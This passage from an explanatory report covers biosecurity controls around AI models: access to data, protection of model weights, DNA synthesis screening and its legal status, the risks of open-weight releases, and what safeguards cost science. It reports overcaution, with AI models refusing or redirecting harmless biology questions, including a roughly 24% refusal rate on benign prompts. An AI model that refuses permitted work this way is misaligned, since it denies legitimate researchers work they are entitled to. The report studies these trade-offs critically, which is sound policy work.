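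If people can put missing data back, access to that data matters too. Steph Guerra, the lead author of the RAND report, told Owens that drug companies already keep much of their data private, and that she is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities. She proposes tiered access, in which legitimate scientists can use the datasets most relevant to misuse.

Open data speeds up science, which is the obvious objection to restricting access. In January 2020, researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus, and vaccine designers started work within days. Tiered access would do the least harm if it covered only a few datasets, such as new measurements of what makes a virus more dangerous. It could do little about data that thousands of people have already downloaded.

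Protecting the weights matters mainly for closed models. One of Anthropic's ASL-3 measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weight files are very large, so a slow transfer gives security staff time to notice a theft. Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and a well-funded intelligence service might still steal the weights.

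### Synthesis screening

Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. A check at this point works the same way whether the buyer used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

A company that screens orders compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and confirms that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the order. Vaccine researchers often need pieces of dangerous viruses, so a match does not prove bad intent. After a match, staff may ask about the customer's institution, project and safety approvals before deciding whether to fill the order.

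Several large DNA makers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members follow a common protocol for both checks and keep records for at least eight years, whereas Mythos conversations are kept for 30 days. The longer retention should help investigators, who have often needed years to trace an attack.

Members of the consortium account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, by a commonly quoted estimate. Screening may stop a smaller share of attackers, because an attacker can look for a seller outside the consortium. Like careful AI companies, members also pay for checks that their competitors can skip. Published tests have found gaps in screening, and AI-assisted design is likely to make screening harder.

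The law does not yet close the gap between members and non-members:

- **United States:** A 2024 federal framework told scientists with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in American rules in September 2026. A Senate bill introduced early that year, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would make screening compulsory.
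- **European Union:** The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments before it can take effect.
- **United Kingdom:** Government guidance published in October 2024 asks sellers to check orders and customers, but it is voluntary.

The case for compulsory screening is unusually strong. It would apply to a fairly small industry in which the leading companies already screen, and it does not depend on knowing what any AI model can do. It was also one of the two measures that experts in the 2025 forecasting survey expected to remove most of the added risk from AI. The other measure, stronger safeguards at AI companies, would do nothing about models that people can download.

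### The hard case of open-weight models

Most of these controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. The BioTIER tests found that the safeguards built into open-weight models are often weak.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate comes from general tests, and the lag in biology may be different. But unless open-weight models are about a year and a half behind in biology, people can already download something comparable to the models that first led Anthropic and OpenAI to add protections in mid-2025.

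Active Site's trial is somewhat reassuring, because it used models from that period with the classifiers off and very few novices completed the core tasks. Newer models are more worrying, because Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached its novice threshold in June 2026. An open-weight equivalent would have appeared by September 2026 if the lag is three months, or would appear in June 2027 if it is a year.

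Developers differ widely in what they test before releasing weights. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as capable in biology as possible, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. The copy fell short of OpenAI's High threshold, and at least one existing open-weight model came close to it on most of the tests, so the release seemed to add little danger. In their June 2025 review, Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, all of which release open-weight models.

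OpenAI's second finding is a reasonable defence of a single release, but it would make a poor general rule. If every developer compared its model only with the best one already available for download, each release could appear to add little danger while the total kept growing. A fixed capability threshold avoids this problem because it doesn't shift with each release.

Developers can first offer a model on their own servers, study how people use it, and publish the weights later if they find nothing alarming. This would also leave time for a laboratory trial. They can also filter dangerous biology out of the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that this made dangerous abilities much harder to restore than removing them after training did. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, so filtering works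 best against people who do not already have it.

A developer can also decide not to publish the weights of a model above a certain threshold, though this would lose some real benefits. Hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to anyone, safety researchers can examine how it works, and no company or government can cut a scientist off from it. These benefits are a good reason to keep publishing most models, but a weaker reason to publish one that shows dangerous biological ability in a serious test, because a mistaken release could not be undone.

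Once people have downloaded a model, only physical controls remain. Synthesis screening, disease surveillance, and stocks of vaccines and treatments would all help, whichever model an attacker used.

### What the controls cost science

The drawbacks of Fable 5's biology block were obvious to everyone who ran into it. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers reacted angrily in June when they learned that the model would redirect some questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

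Averages can hide how much this affects biologists. VKTR reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects. If 2% of sessions were about biology and the safeguards interrupted all of them, the overall figure could still be below 5%. The BioTIER results are more informative because they cover only biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to answer about 24% of the harmless prompts, though the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, where fewer questions come close to dangerous subjects.

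The August update helped patients and students more than scientists. Anthropic later said that the 85% reduction applied to harmless questions about basic biology and medicine.

Some of the blocked research could lead to new medicines. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, and nearly 50% of them did so in laboratory tests, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. A laboratory without such a model might have to make and test several times as many designs to find as many that work.

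Biologists may not need the best model to get most of this benefit. Anthropic reports that on a similar design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. The life sciences programme covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. Giving vetted scientists a slightly weaker model with looser safeguards could therefore preserve much of the benefit while limiting how many people have access to the strongest one.

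Professional biologists waited up to five months after Fable's launch in June before they could apply for Mythos. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to develop, so the wait probably made little difference to most projects. In an epidemic, the same delay could lead to many deaths. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for work such as disease surveillance and treatments. Companies could also approve public health laboratories in advance, so they don't have to apply during an outbreak.

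Access rules exclude some scientists because of where they work. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories is open only to US universities, so a university elsewhere needs a business or enterprise agreement. Requirements such as a named lead for insider threats are easy for a large drug company to meet and hard for a start-up with five employees. A laboratory in a poor country may face both problems, even if it is the first to see a new disease. AI companies still need to check that an institution exists and controls its staff, which is harder in some countries than in others. Regional health agencies could help by vouching for laboratories they already know.

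A company that can refuse or suspend a scientist at its sole discretion also has a lot of power over research. It might reject a competitor, or reject difficult cases because wrongly approving someone would be more embarrassing than wrongly refusing them. Anthropic's partnership with the US government involves a public authority, but foreign scientists have reason to be wary of that too, after the Commerce Department cut off their access in June. It would be fairer if a regulator published the criteria and rejected applicants could appeal to someone outside the company.

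The United States already requires people to pass a security check under the Federal Select Agent Program before they handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. AI companies could accept that approval as evidence of a scientist's identity and legitimate purpose, so that scientists wouldn't have to prove both to each company. Companies would still need another way to vet the many biologists who never work with those pathogens.
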